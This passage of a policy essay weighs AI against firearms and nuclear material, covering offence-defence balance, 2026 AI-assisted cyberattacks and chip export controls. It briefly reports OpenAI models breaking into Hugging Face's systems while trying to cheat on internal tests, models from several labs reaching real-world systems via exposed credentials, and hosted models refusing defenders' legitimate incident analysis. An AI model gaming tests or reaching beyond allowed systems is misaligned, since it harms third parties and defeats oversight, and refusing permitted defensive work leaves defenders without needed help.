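Meta has no clause that loosens safeguards because of a rival's release. In April 2026 it also changed its main test for a high-risk model. Previously a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and now it only has to "substantially contribute" to one. Under the old wording, Meta could argue that a model was not high-risk because a rival's model could enable the same scenario. Under the new wording, two equally capable models can both contribute substantially. But the same revision loosened the rule for high-risk models from "Do not release"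 to "Deploy with mitigations".

For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues propose duties that depend on how a model compares with the best closed ones.

| Open-weight model compared with the closed frontier | Duties |
|---|---|
| Above it | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with it | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
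| Well below it | Simplified tests and self-governance by industry and the community |

The scheme puts the most effort into the releases most likely to add something new. Its weakness is that the frontier moves, so a model that can help a novice make a weapon might belong in the top row this year and the bottom row in two years, without becoming any less dangerous. An open model that only matches the frontier can also still add risk, because the closed models have safeguards that an open one will lose. The framework partly makes up for these problems by recommending lower danger thresholds for open models than for hosted ones and suspending any release that crosses certain red lines, however it compares with the frontier. One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself and would benefit from light duties on models behind the frontier.

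### A baseline for each decision-maker

A baseline should hold fixed whatever the person deciding cannot change. Different people can change different things, so one baseline won't suit everyone.

A developer can't recall weights that other companies have published, so when it assesses its own release, it should compare the model with the best tools attackers can already get, including open-weight models. It should count a rival's hosted model only to the extent that attackers can get past the safeguards. If it expects a rival to release a model later, holding back would help for less time, but it would still help. The developer has an interest in believing that others will release anyway, so it should publish its evidence for that belief, along with the risk measured from a fixed date.

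A regulator can make rules for every developer in its jurisdiction, so it has to decide what the whole field should do and shouldn't treat each company's next release as inevitable. It should measure risk from a fixed date, so that ten small steps count as one large one. It still needs the developer's baseline to check whether a particular order would work, because withholding one model achieves little if people can download an equally capable one. Like a developer, a national regulator also has to take foreign companies' releases as given. The United States can tell American developers not to publish weights, but it can't give Moonshot the same order, so its rules can reduce only part of the risk it measures.

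The fixed date will eventually need to move, as defences improve and the world of 2021 becomes irrelevant. A regulator that moves it should have to explain why the risk added since the old date is acceptable. If the baseline instead moves with every release, nobody has to give that explanation.

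## Is it like a firearm? How far harm scales and whether defenders gain

Marginal uplift measures how much a model raises one attempt's chance of success. To judge the danger, we also need to know how many attempts there will be, how much damage each success does, and how much the same model helps the people under attack. People who compare AI to firearms see a gun as an individual's tool. In their view, one owner can hurt only so many people, the guilt for misuse rests with that owner, and everyone else can be safe by having a gun too. If AI shares these features, the sensible policy is to let people have it and punish those who misuse it.

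### The case for arming everyone

In *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, published on the website American Thinker in September 2023, Dean argues that AI, like guns, is safer when it is widely available. Two countries that fire nuclear weapons at each other both lose, he says, because neither can disable the other's missiles in time, so safety depends on keeping the weapons in the hands of a few rational actors. He thinks guns are different because the best counter to a mass shooter is another armed person, so people are safer when guns are widespread than when only the state or only criminals have them. To show that intelligence works the same way, he gives the example of a criminal trial, where a defendant with no legal training gets a lawyer who can match the prosecutor. He argues that freely available models would similarly let the public match large companies.

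A trial is a poor model of an attack. The judge makes both lawyers argue the same question at the same time, whereas an attacker chooses the target and the moment. The attacker may also need only one opening, while the defender has to close them all. Two sides with equal tools can therefore have very unequal chances. Dean's remarks on nuclear weapons are more useful. He opposes wide ownership of these weapons because nobody can defend against them, so his classification depends on whether defense is possible. By the same reasoning, people should have free access to an AI capability only if others can counter it, which may be true of only some capabilities.

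A separate argument against bans is that they disarm only the people who obey them, hence the slogan that only outlaws will have AI. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* applies this to proposals for banning superintelligent AI. The author accepts that regulation might work for a while, because a large data centre is about as hard to hide as an illegal gun factory, but expects cheaper computing to make the research possible in somebody's basement eventually. The author would instead prohibit the use of AI to control dams, power plants and, in most situations, weapons. Outlaws could ignore those rules too, but the rules would also bind the operators of dams and power plants. The author's own proposals therefore suggest that a prohibition can work if, like this one, it binds people whom a government can easily find and inspect.

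Amodei used the outlaw argument in July 2026, in Anthropic's reply to the open letter. He wrote that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese open-weight models would do nothing against cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. That seems right about a ban on use. A rule against publishing dangerous weights is different because it binds a small number of known developers, and if they all obey it, attackers have no such weights to download. The outlaw argument applies again when a developer is in a country that the rule doesn't reach.

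There is some evidence about where attackers get their models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises organisations on defending their computers, described a wave of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used cheap open models or bought access to models from illegal resellers. The reselling fits the slogan, since those attackers got round the providers' rules. The use of open models is not evidence for or against it, because publishing them was legal.

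In *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (reprinted by Open Forum as *Balance of terror*), Wroe (2026) doubts that good users will cancel out bad ones. He points out that Cold War strategists spent careers working out a stable arrangement between two nuclear powers, whereas here there would be 8.3 billion players. Even if things eventually settled down, there could be a very destructive period first. He also notes that Zuckerberg left biological threats out of his balance of power, and concludes that a strategy with such an exception can't be very reliable for cyberattacks either.

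That last conclusion doesn't follow. Defence may be harder in biology than in computing, in which case Zuckerberg was right to treat them differently. Wroe's argument from guns is also weaker than it sounds. He says gun-death statistics show that arming the law-abiding doesn't reduce harm, but he gives no figures, and Dean draws the opposite lesson, also without figures. The comparison can't settle what will happen with AI while people disagree about what happened with guns. But Wroe's worry about the period before defenders catch up doesn't depend on guns. He thinks defenders can keep pace with attackers if companies release models cautiously, so his disagreement with Zuckerberg is partly about timing.

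### Two risks with the same average

The scale of a risk is its expected harm, N × p × H, where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that each succeeds, and H is the harm from each success. Two risks can have the same expected harm and still need very different rules, as these invented figures for one year show.

| | Common attacks | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | 10,000 | 1 |
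| Chance of success (p) | 100% | 1% |
| People harmed by a success (H) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected number of people harmed | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The common attacks harm about 27 people a day. Police can catch an attacker after the first victim and prevent further attacks, courts can order compensation, and insurers can work out a premium. The government can also learn from experience. If it introduces a licence and the annual total falls to 9,000, it will see the drop in the next year's figures.

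Because the disaster is rare, there is usually no data on it to learn from. With a 1% yearly risk, the chance of getting through fifty years without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If a rule halved the yearly risk, that chance would rise to about 78%, so we could infer little from fifty years without a disaster about whether the rule had worked or had ever been necessary. If the disaster did happen, no attacker could compensate a million people, and punishing him would come too late for them. A rule against this kind of risk has to work before the attempt, for example by guarding materials or checking who gets access. Governments would have to adopt it on the basis of an argument, because there would be no record of harm.

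People who oppose restrictions can fairly object that the 1% is a guess nobody can easily refute, and that the conclusion depends heavily on it. If the true chance were 0.001%, the expected harm would be 10 people a year, and a burdensome rule would be hard to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same difficulty about forecasts of extinction.

Guns mostly produce the common kind of risk. A gun makes an attack more likely to succeed and more harmful, but a shooter can hit only people within range, and only until the ammunition runs out or somebody intervenes. AI can loosen this limit in two ways. One person can run many copies of a model against different targets, so the number of attempts no longer depends on the number of attackers. And if the targets share a weakness, many small attacks can amount to a large one. If ten thousand companies use the same program, the discovery of a flaw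 in it makes them all vulnerable at once. A virus that spreads from person to person is worse still, because it keeps doing harm without further effort by the attacker.

The claim about guilt has a problem too, because a gun normally fires when someone pulls the trigger, but no malicious user sent OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reports that the models were trying to cheat on OpenAI's internal tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, writes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A law that punishes only deliberate misuse would not cover these cases. A court might still hold the developer liable for carelessness,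 as it might hold a gunmaker liable for a pistol that goes off when dropped. But people who compare AI to guns usually want to avoid putting responsibility on the manufacturer.

### When the same knowledge helps defenders more

Whether people can protect themselves by being armed too depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology or piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe list the factors that determine this balance when researchers publish something dangerous.

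How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. They may not understand the paper, or it may leave out too much of what they need. The attackers who gain most are therefore those with enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Who they are depends on what the researchers publish. A scientific insight mainly helps attackers who are nearly experts, finished code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

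Defenders also gain little from knowledge that they would have had anyway or can't use. Three further factors affect them:

- how many more people start looking for a solution once they hear of the problem
- whether an effective solution exists
- how difficult and costly it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it

Publishing software flaws often makes people safer because the flaws can be fixed and the fixes are easy to spread. A programmer can often write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, within weeks. The patch solves the problem completely, and many computers install it automatically over the internet. So security researchers usually warn the software's maker first and publish the flaw once there has been time to write a patch. Other weaknesses are harder to fix.

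| Weakness | Is there an effective defence? | How does it reach people? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in software | Usually a patch | Often automatically, over the internet |
| Master-key locks in large buildings | Only replacing the whole system | Someone has to change the locks in each building |
| Trust in a familiar voice, which AI can imitate | Nothing simple | People have to change how they recognise each other |
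| New virus | Sometimes a vaccine, though there is still none for HIV | Health workers have to reach each person |
| Nuclear attack | Nothing adequate | Shelters give minor protection |

A custom that suits one field can cause trouble in another. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to defeat master-key systems, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. In his own field, people expect to publish flaws because somebody can then repair them. Attackers and defenders may also need different knowledge, as with nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

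In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would favour defenders less often than publishing software flaws does. They expected AI to exploit mainly social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a voice on the telephone. Models that hack partly weaken this argument, because they can attack ordinary software flaws, which people know how to fix. The comparison with software that Shevlane and Dafoe warned against therefore fits hacking better now than it did in 2020.

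Even so, a patch helps only those who install it in time, and AI that speeds up patching can still leave a company worse off if it saves attackers more time. Suppose attackers need 30 days after a flaw is announced to build a working attack, and a company needs 40 days to install the patch. The company is vulnerable for 10 days. Now suppose AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the company's to 20. The company patches twice as fast, but it is vulnerable for 19 days. To be better off than without AI, it would have to install the patch in less than 11 days.

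### What happened in 2026

Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the NCSC had found a marked rise in fast, low-cost attacks across many sectors. Martin adds that the rise began in September and that the attackers used software security teams had designed to test their own defences. The software was faster and more thorough than people working without it, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses it exploited were new, and the NCSC said the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker didn't already have. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, and standard good practice could have prevented nearly all of them.

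These findings fit the firearm comparison fairly well. Attackers make more attempts when attacks are easier, and a more thorough search probably makes each attempt more likely to succeed. The NCSC didn't measure the harm per success, but the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses and tools, which gives no reason to think it had grown much. Some victims were important, though. One of the attack programs was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

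Defenders were also using AI, and early in the autumn they seemed to be doing well. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains the core of Linux, a free operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not at that point seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise in attacks. The two reports are compatible because the attacks exploited weaknesses that people already knew how to prevent, including some, such as exposed passwords, that software patches don't fix.

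Finding flaws faster may not even help the organisation that finds them. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the NCSC's warning that searching for flaws with AI could leave an organisation less secure if it has no process for ranking and fixing them. The agency thinks that for most organisations, installing existing patches and controlling access still matter more than looking for unknown flaws.

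David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks that attackers can, for now, use AI more freely than defenders. According to Martin, Chismon reasons that automated systems are good at tasks with a clear result, and an attack either works or doesn't, while defence often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a bad repair can shut down the system the defender wanted to protect, so a person has to weigh each defensive step and answer for it. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between the damage from an attack and the damage from a botched defence.

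If Chismon is right, giving both sides the same model helps the attacker more, at least until someone makes automatic repairs safe enough to trust. This is a problem for the "good guy with an AI" argument. Better access to models wouldn't solve it, because responsibility for keeping a system working would still hold back the defender but not the attacker.

Others expect the advantage to be temporary. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security research institute, people had similar worries in the 2000s, when easy-to-use hacking tools became widely available. Attackers did use them, but serious defenders also adopted them to test their own systems. The commentary predicts that AI will follow the same course, after a period in which it exposes some organisations before they can respond. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, is less confident. According to Computer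 Weekly, he thinks cyberspace has stayed free of catastrophe partly because people could normally offset harmful uses of advanced code with good ones. He thinks this may no longer hold with AI, and he worries most about powerful capabilities reaching new people.

Hacking tools are a closer match for AI models than guns are, but they still needed skilled users, which limited the number of attackers. AI agents need less skill to use. The history of hacking tools is therefore better evidence that defenders will adopt AI than that they will catch up with attackers.

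The NCSC's reassurance about novelty may not last either. On 1 December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), just after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built, in which nobody had planted a flaw. The NCSC now wants companies to expose less of their systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Patching that fast would reduce the company's 20 days in the example above to less than one. Some companies will struggle to find help with this. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) describes a report that some security firms lack the capacity to take on new clients, though not everyone in the industry agrees that there is a shortage.

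Each successful attack could also do more harm. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. An attack that cut off a region's electricity would be much closer to the rare disaster in the table than to the common attacks, and the rules for guns would suit it badly.

### A good guy with an AI

Hugging Face's response to the break-in of July 2026 is the closest thing to a test of the slogan. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose models had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). The intruders got in through the system that processes datasets, collected credentials and moved through several of the company's internal computer clusters over a weekend, in many thousands of separate actions.

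Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and the model detected the intruders from a pattern among those alerts. Staff then wanted AI to reconstruct what the intruders had done, but the hosted models refused, so they used GLM 5.2, the Chinese open-weight model. Running the analysis on the company's own machines also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need one.

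The episode gives less support to the July letter's claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. GLM 5.2 was probably less capable than the unreleased OpenAI models, but it was still good enough to trace their work. Hugging Face mainly needed a model that would do the work and could run on machines it controlled.

The gun comparison also misdescribes what the model did. An armed bystander stops a shooter by shooting back, but GLM 5.2 helped staff understand an intrusion. The staff removed the intruders by closing the way in, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. The company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. A defender's AI is more like an alarm and a team of locksmiths than a gun, and its usefulness depends on the repairs that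 follow.

Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Providers could reduce the problem by verifying defenders in advance and refusing their requests less often. Defenders would still have to send stolen credentials to another company during an emergency, so some would prefer to run their own model. This is a strong reason to make a few capable open models available to them, but not to open every stronger model. Each new release also helps attackers, and defenders may already have what they need for this kind of work.

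### Defending against a virus

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* discusses defence only in terms of computer security, arguing that open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses. It never mentions biology. Amodei's main example, in Anthropic's reply, is biological. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defence against it would take several years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

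Shevlane and Dafoe's factors mostly support him. Defenders can't patch the human body over the internet as they can software. Even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, researchers would still have to test it, factories would have to make it, and health workers would have to give it to people one at a time. An outbreak that doubled every week would grow from one case to more than a million in 20 weeks if nothing slowed it down. Halving the time to a vaccine from two years to one would be a remarkable success for defenders, but the vaccine would still come far too late to prevent that.

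One reply is that defence doesn't have to wait for a vaccine. Masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection work against many viruses, and governments can prepare them before anyone knows which virus is coming. This is a good reason to invest in them, but it only weakly supports the argument that openness helps defenders, because these measures mostly need money, equipment and organisation. AI can help more with designing drugs and vaccines. But most people who do that work are in laboratories, companies and health agencies that a provider can identify, so most of them could use a hosted model with fewer restrictions. In computer security, almost everyone with a computer is a defender, so checking them all would be much harder.

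A better reply is that no model has been shown to do what Amodei describes. In the large laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, novices gained little. Amodei is himself cautious, writing that such models "may" be able to do this, and that it is "at least as likely" as not that broad access will fail to favour defenders. He wants tests before release to settle the question. But his argument depends on both how much a model helps an attacker and how quickly a society could respond to a new virus, and tests can measure the first far more easily than the second.

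The signers could therefore be right about computer security and Amodei right about biology. By Dean's standard, help with finding software flaws belongs with guns, at least while the flaws can be fixed in time, and help with making a pandemic virus belongs with nuclear weapons. But a developer who publishes a general-purpose model may be publishing both kinds of help together. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one promising way to make open-weight models safer. If developers could reliably leave the most dangerous biology out of a model, they could give defenders the hacking ability without it.

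## Is it like fissile material? Whether there is something scarce to guard

Dean kept nuclear weapons out of the firearm class because nobody can defend against them. That is a reason to control them, but it doesn't explain how governments have managed to. The usual explanation is that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make and inspectors can track. People who compare AI to fissile material claim that AI has a similar input, and most of them mean advanced chips.

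### Why guarding the material has worked

Many countries have uranium ore, but nobody can make a bomb from ore alone. Turning it into weapons material takes large plants, specialised machines and years of work, and building such plants is likely to attract attention. That makes the material a chokepoint. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to build them and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) describes how IAEA inspectors visit civil sites such as power plants and research reactors to check that nobody is diverting material to military use. The inspectors don't need to know what any physicist has learned to do this.

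Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than officials once feared. In the 1960s, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, US defence secretary Robert McNamara named eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. By that date, China had them, and Israel had them without admitting it. India and South Africa followed, though South Africa later dismantled its weapons. The other four never built any.

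Scarce material is only part of the reason that few countries have nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan have long had the industry to make fissile material, but they chose to rely on treaties and American protection instead. The nuclear record therefore makes guarding an input look more effective than it would be against a country determined to evade the controls. Predictions of similar success for chip controls should account for this, because no major power has promised to do without advanced AI.

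### A magazine article and a bomb on paper

In February 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the US Department of Energy an article about how hydrogen bombs work and asked it to check the facts. The author, Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources. The editor wanted to show that secrecy didn't make the country safe. The government asked a court to stop publication, arguing that even public facts can become dangerous when someone selects and combines them.

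In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) ordered the magazine not to publish the article, and he believed the order was the first of its kind in American history. He didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since making the weapon also takes a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he found ideas in it that he could not find in public sources, and thought they might save a medium-sized country time by offering "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary point out of an equation, an error no other physicist noticed for about a year. He also reasoned that if he wrongly silenced the magazine, someone could correct the error later, but if he wrongly let it publish, the result might be "thermonuclear annihilation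 for us all".

The information got out despite the order. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator pointing out where the information had already appeared in print. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers published it. Another newspaper printed a letter in which a private citizen, Charles Hansen, revealed the secret. The government dropped the case, an appeals court cancelled the order, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November. Five countries had the hydrogen bomb at the time. Only India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested one, and nobody has shown that the article helped either.

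American officials had already tested how much protection secrecy offered. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts had begun to worry about which "Nth country" would come next. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory set two young physicists, and later a third, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified records, the supervisors communicated with them only in writing so that facial expressions couldn't give anything away. The physicists finished a design in about three years. The laboratory placed all three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, so they were not typical beginners.

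It is unclear whether the design would have worked. A State Department notice called it workable, and one of the physicists recalled decades later that a senior colleague had compared its probable force with that of the Hiroshima bomb. But in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) sees no good evidence that the design was a success. Censors have removed most of the laboratory's own critique, but one surviving passage calls confidence in the expected force unwarranted.

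Even with a perfect design, the three physicists would have been a long way from a bomb. Plutonium was the main expense in the project's cost estimate, which included about $60 million for the plants and several hundred people to run them. James Frank, who edited the project's report, added that understanding is much harder to pass on than blueprints. People now make the same point about hands-on skill in biology.

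Nuclear knowledge and nuclear material are therefore different reference classes. Governments have kept fairly good control of the material for decades, but a court order couldn't contain the knowledge for a year, and three able newcomers could work out much of it from a library. Anyone who cites nuclear history to argue that AI can or can't be controlled has to say which of the two AI resembles. A model's explanation of how a weapon works resembles the knowledge, though it may still do harm by saving someone time, as Warren feared. Something in AI would resemble the material only if it were hard to copy.

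### What plays the part of uranium?

There are three main candidates: the chips that developers train models on, the weights that result, and the data that goes in.

| | Is it scarce? | Can others detect it? | Can people copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, few countries make it | Yes, through large plants and measurable stocks | No |
| Advanced chips | Yes, one company makes most of the best ones | Partly: big data centres stand out, small shipments don't | No, not without a very advanced factory |
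| Model weights | Only while the developer keeps them private | Hardly, they are files | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Training data | Mostly not, since much of it is public text | Hardly | Yes, at almost no cost |

Training data is the weakest candidate for something scarce to guard, although a few kinds, such as the results of dangerous experiments, may exist in only a handful of laboratories that could keep them private. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can guard them. A government can only forbid people to copy them, as the United States once tried to do with encryption software.

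That leaves chips as the scarce input to guard. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) see the dependence on finite physical inputs as the one similarity that helps people who want to control both technologies. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced model requires a large supply of advanced chips. The chip supply chain is also narrow. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison but describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and builds chips designed mostly by Nvidia.

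Huang called the uranium comparison lousy because China can make chips itself. But it can make only a small number. In 2026 the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, cited estimates that Huawei would probably produce 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as America that year, and that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, not counting smuggled ones. On present figures Patel has the stronger factual case, but Huang would have it if Chinese factories came close to matching foreign ones.

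AI Frontiers expects something like that to happen eventually, and concludes that AI has no real equivalent of enriched uranium. But the contrast is weaker than it looks, since enriched uranium is also scarce because few countries have the machines and skills to make it. Several countries have acquired these despite efforts to stop them. Pakistan, for example, worked from centrifuge designs that one of its scientists had taken from the Netherlands. Either input can stop being scarce, but the commercial rewards for ending the scarcity are far larger with chips, and export controls add to them by giving Chinese customers a reason to buy from Chinese factories.

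### The argument for guarding chips

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* makes the fullest case for chip controls. He published it in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models at lower cost. Many people took DeepSeek's result as proof that the controls had failed.

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training them. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important programming tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Developers also keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given level of ability, and he guesses that the cost falls to about a quarter each year. He argues that they spend the savings on still better models rather than buying fewer chips, because better models are worth so much. He considers DeepSeek's low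 costs roughly in line with this trend and expects American companies to match them soon.

He then argues that building AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips, and that only well-enforced controls can keep China from getting that many. If the controls work, he says, the United States and its allies will lead for at least a while, and the lead might last because AI systems can eventually help build better ones. He fears that if the controls fail, China would put more of its talent and money into military uses of AI.

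Anthropic's statement of July 2026 repeats the argument and clarifies which danger it addresses. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has. This danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. His second fear is that individuals will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He claims only that chip controls help with this indirectly, by slowing the training of models outside the reach of US law.

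A chokepoint also helps only if those who control it agree to use it. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the United States was easing its ban and moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

### What gets past the controls

Amodei conceded in 2025 that smugglers could get tens of thousands of chips into China. He thought $1 billion of trade could be hidden but $10 billion would be hard to hide, and a million chips might be physically difficult to move. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch estimates between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China.

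Amodei's essay put the price of 50,000 chips of the H100's generation at about $1 billion. At that rate, 660,000 would cost $13 billion, more than he thought anyone could easily hide. This estimate is rough, partly because newer chips deliver more computing power per dollar, but he probably underestimated the smugglers. Much of the trade still left traces. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Physical goods are easier to trace than files, but investigators often find the evidence after the chips have arrived.

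Enforcement also depends on sellers. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that in November 2026 fifteen security and AI policy specialists asked the US Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept supplying customers after seeing evidence that they were diverting chips. Their letter does not prove that it had. Some chips may also change hands more openly. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Leasing is a problem for any system based on guarding objects, because a customer in another country can use a chip remotely without taking possession of it.

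Distillation gets past the controls without moving any chips, because training on a stronger model's answers takes much less computing than reaching the same level from scratch. Amodei says that this lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would normally allow and can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or past it. Nuclear control has never had a similar problem, because nobody can make plutonium from information alone. To stop distillation, a company has to monitor its users' accounts, and inspecting data centres would do little to help.

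How far behind are the models that anyone can download? The answer depends on the test.

| Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, average from January 2026 to that spring | 4 months |
| Epoch AI on hacking ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Tests whose questions are public | 4–6 months |
| Tests whose questions are private | 8–10 months |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI's data on open and closed models, the second from its *Open-weight models*, and the last two from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests. Open models may look better on public tests because their developers can prepare for the questions, so the private tests are probably a fairer guide to general ability. By any of these figures, the public can download an ability within a year of its first appearance in a closed model. The figures don't isolate the effect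 of chip controls, because nobody knows how large the gap would be if Chinese developers could buy all the chips they wanted.

The most serious difference from uranium is that training keeps getting cheaper. Amodei guesses that the cost of training a model to a given level falls to a quarter every year, and the amount of material in a bomb doesn't shrink that way. If a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus costs $100 million to train today, an equally capable one would cost $25 million next year and about $100,000 after five years. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year, so a purchase that stands out today will soon look ordinary. Amodei replies that developers reinvest their savings in better models, which is a good answer if the aim is to stay ahead of China but doesn't help keep everyone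 below a fixed level of danger, because the virus is no less deadly when better models exist elsewhere.

### One technology with many uses

AI Frontiers objects that AI is general-purpose, whereas the most important use of nuclear fission in world politics is in weapons. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Klyman and Piliero make the objection more precise. A country can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries based on that distinction. They slightly overstate it by saying that these steps have no peaceful purpose, since France and Japan have separated plutonium for reactor fuel. But countries can still negotiate over the distinction, and AI has nothing comparable. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help someone find a nerve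 agent.

This affects how much harm controls do more than whether they are feasible. A country that gives up enrichment can still have electricity, but one that can't buy advanced chips loses medical research and business software along with military uses, so chip controls hurt many people who threaten nobody. It also makes inspection less useful. An IAEA inspector can measure uranium to find out whether it is suitable for a weapon, but can't tell from counting the chips in a data centre what a model trained on them will be able to do. An "IAEA for AI", which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both favoured, according to AI Frontiers, would have to examine the models as well.

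AI Frontiers also objects that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is all-or-nothing, because even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position. The value of an AI model, like that of an aircraft or an engine, increases with its performance, so there is no single threshold for a treaty to enforce.

That is a fair criticism of treaties that copy the nuclear one, but leaky controls are also more worthwhile when the value of computing power rises continuously with the amount. If a third of a country's weapons material had been smuggled in, nuclear control would have failed, because a small part of it could be enough for a bomb. Smuggling on the scale of Epoch's median estimate raises China's share of the world's leading AI computing power from about 5% to about 8%. If more computing power always brings more advantage, holding China to 8% still achieves something. AI Frontiers allows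 that superintelligence might one day give whoever built it a lasting lead. AI would then be more like the bomb, and being first by a few months could matter enormously.

Both sides agree that controls delay rivals, but they disagree about how useful the delay is. Amodei hopes to turn it into a lasting lead. AI Frontiers expects competitors to catch up and asks what the country imposing the controls will do before then. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that controls can delay a rival but denies that they can decide who leads. It notes that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and it would prefer that the United States compete to attract engineers and users. But downloads measure popularity, so they don't address Amodei's main fear, which is a model that only a military would download.

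### Training a model and using a finished one

Klyman and Piliero distinguish between two tasks that are often both called "control". They think governments can limit who builds the most advanced models, because building them takes so many chips, but that preventing the misuse or spread of those models afterwards is nearly impossible.

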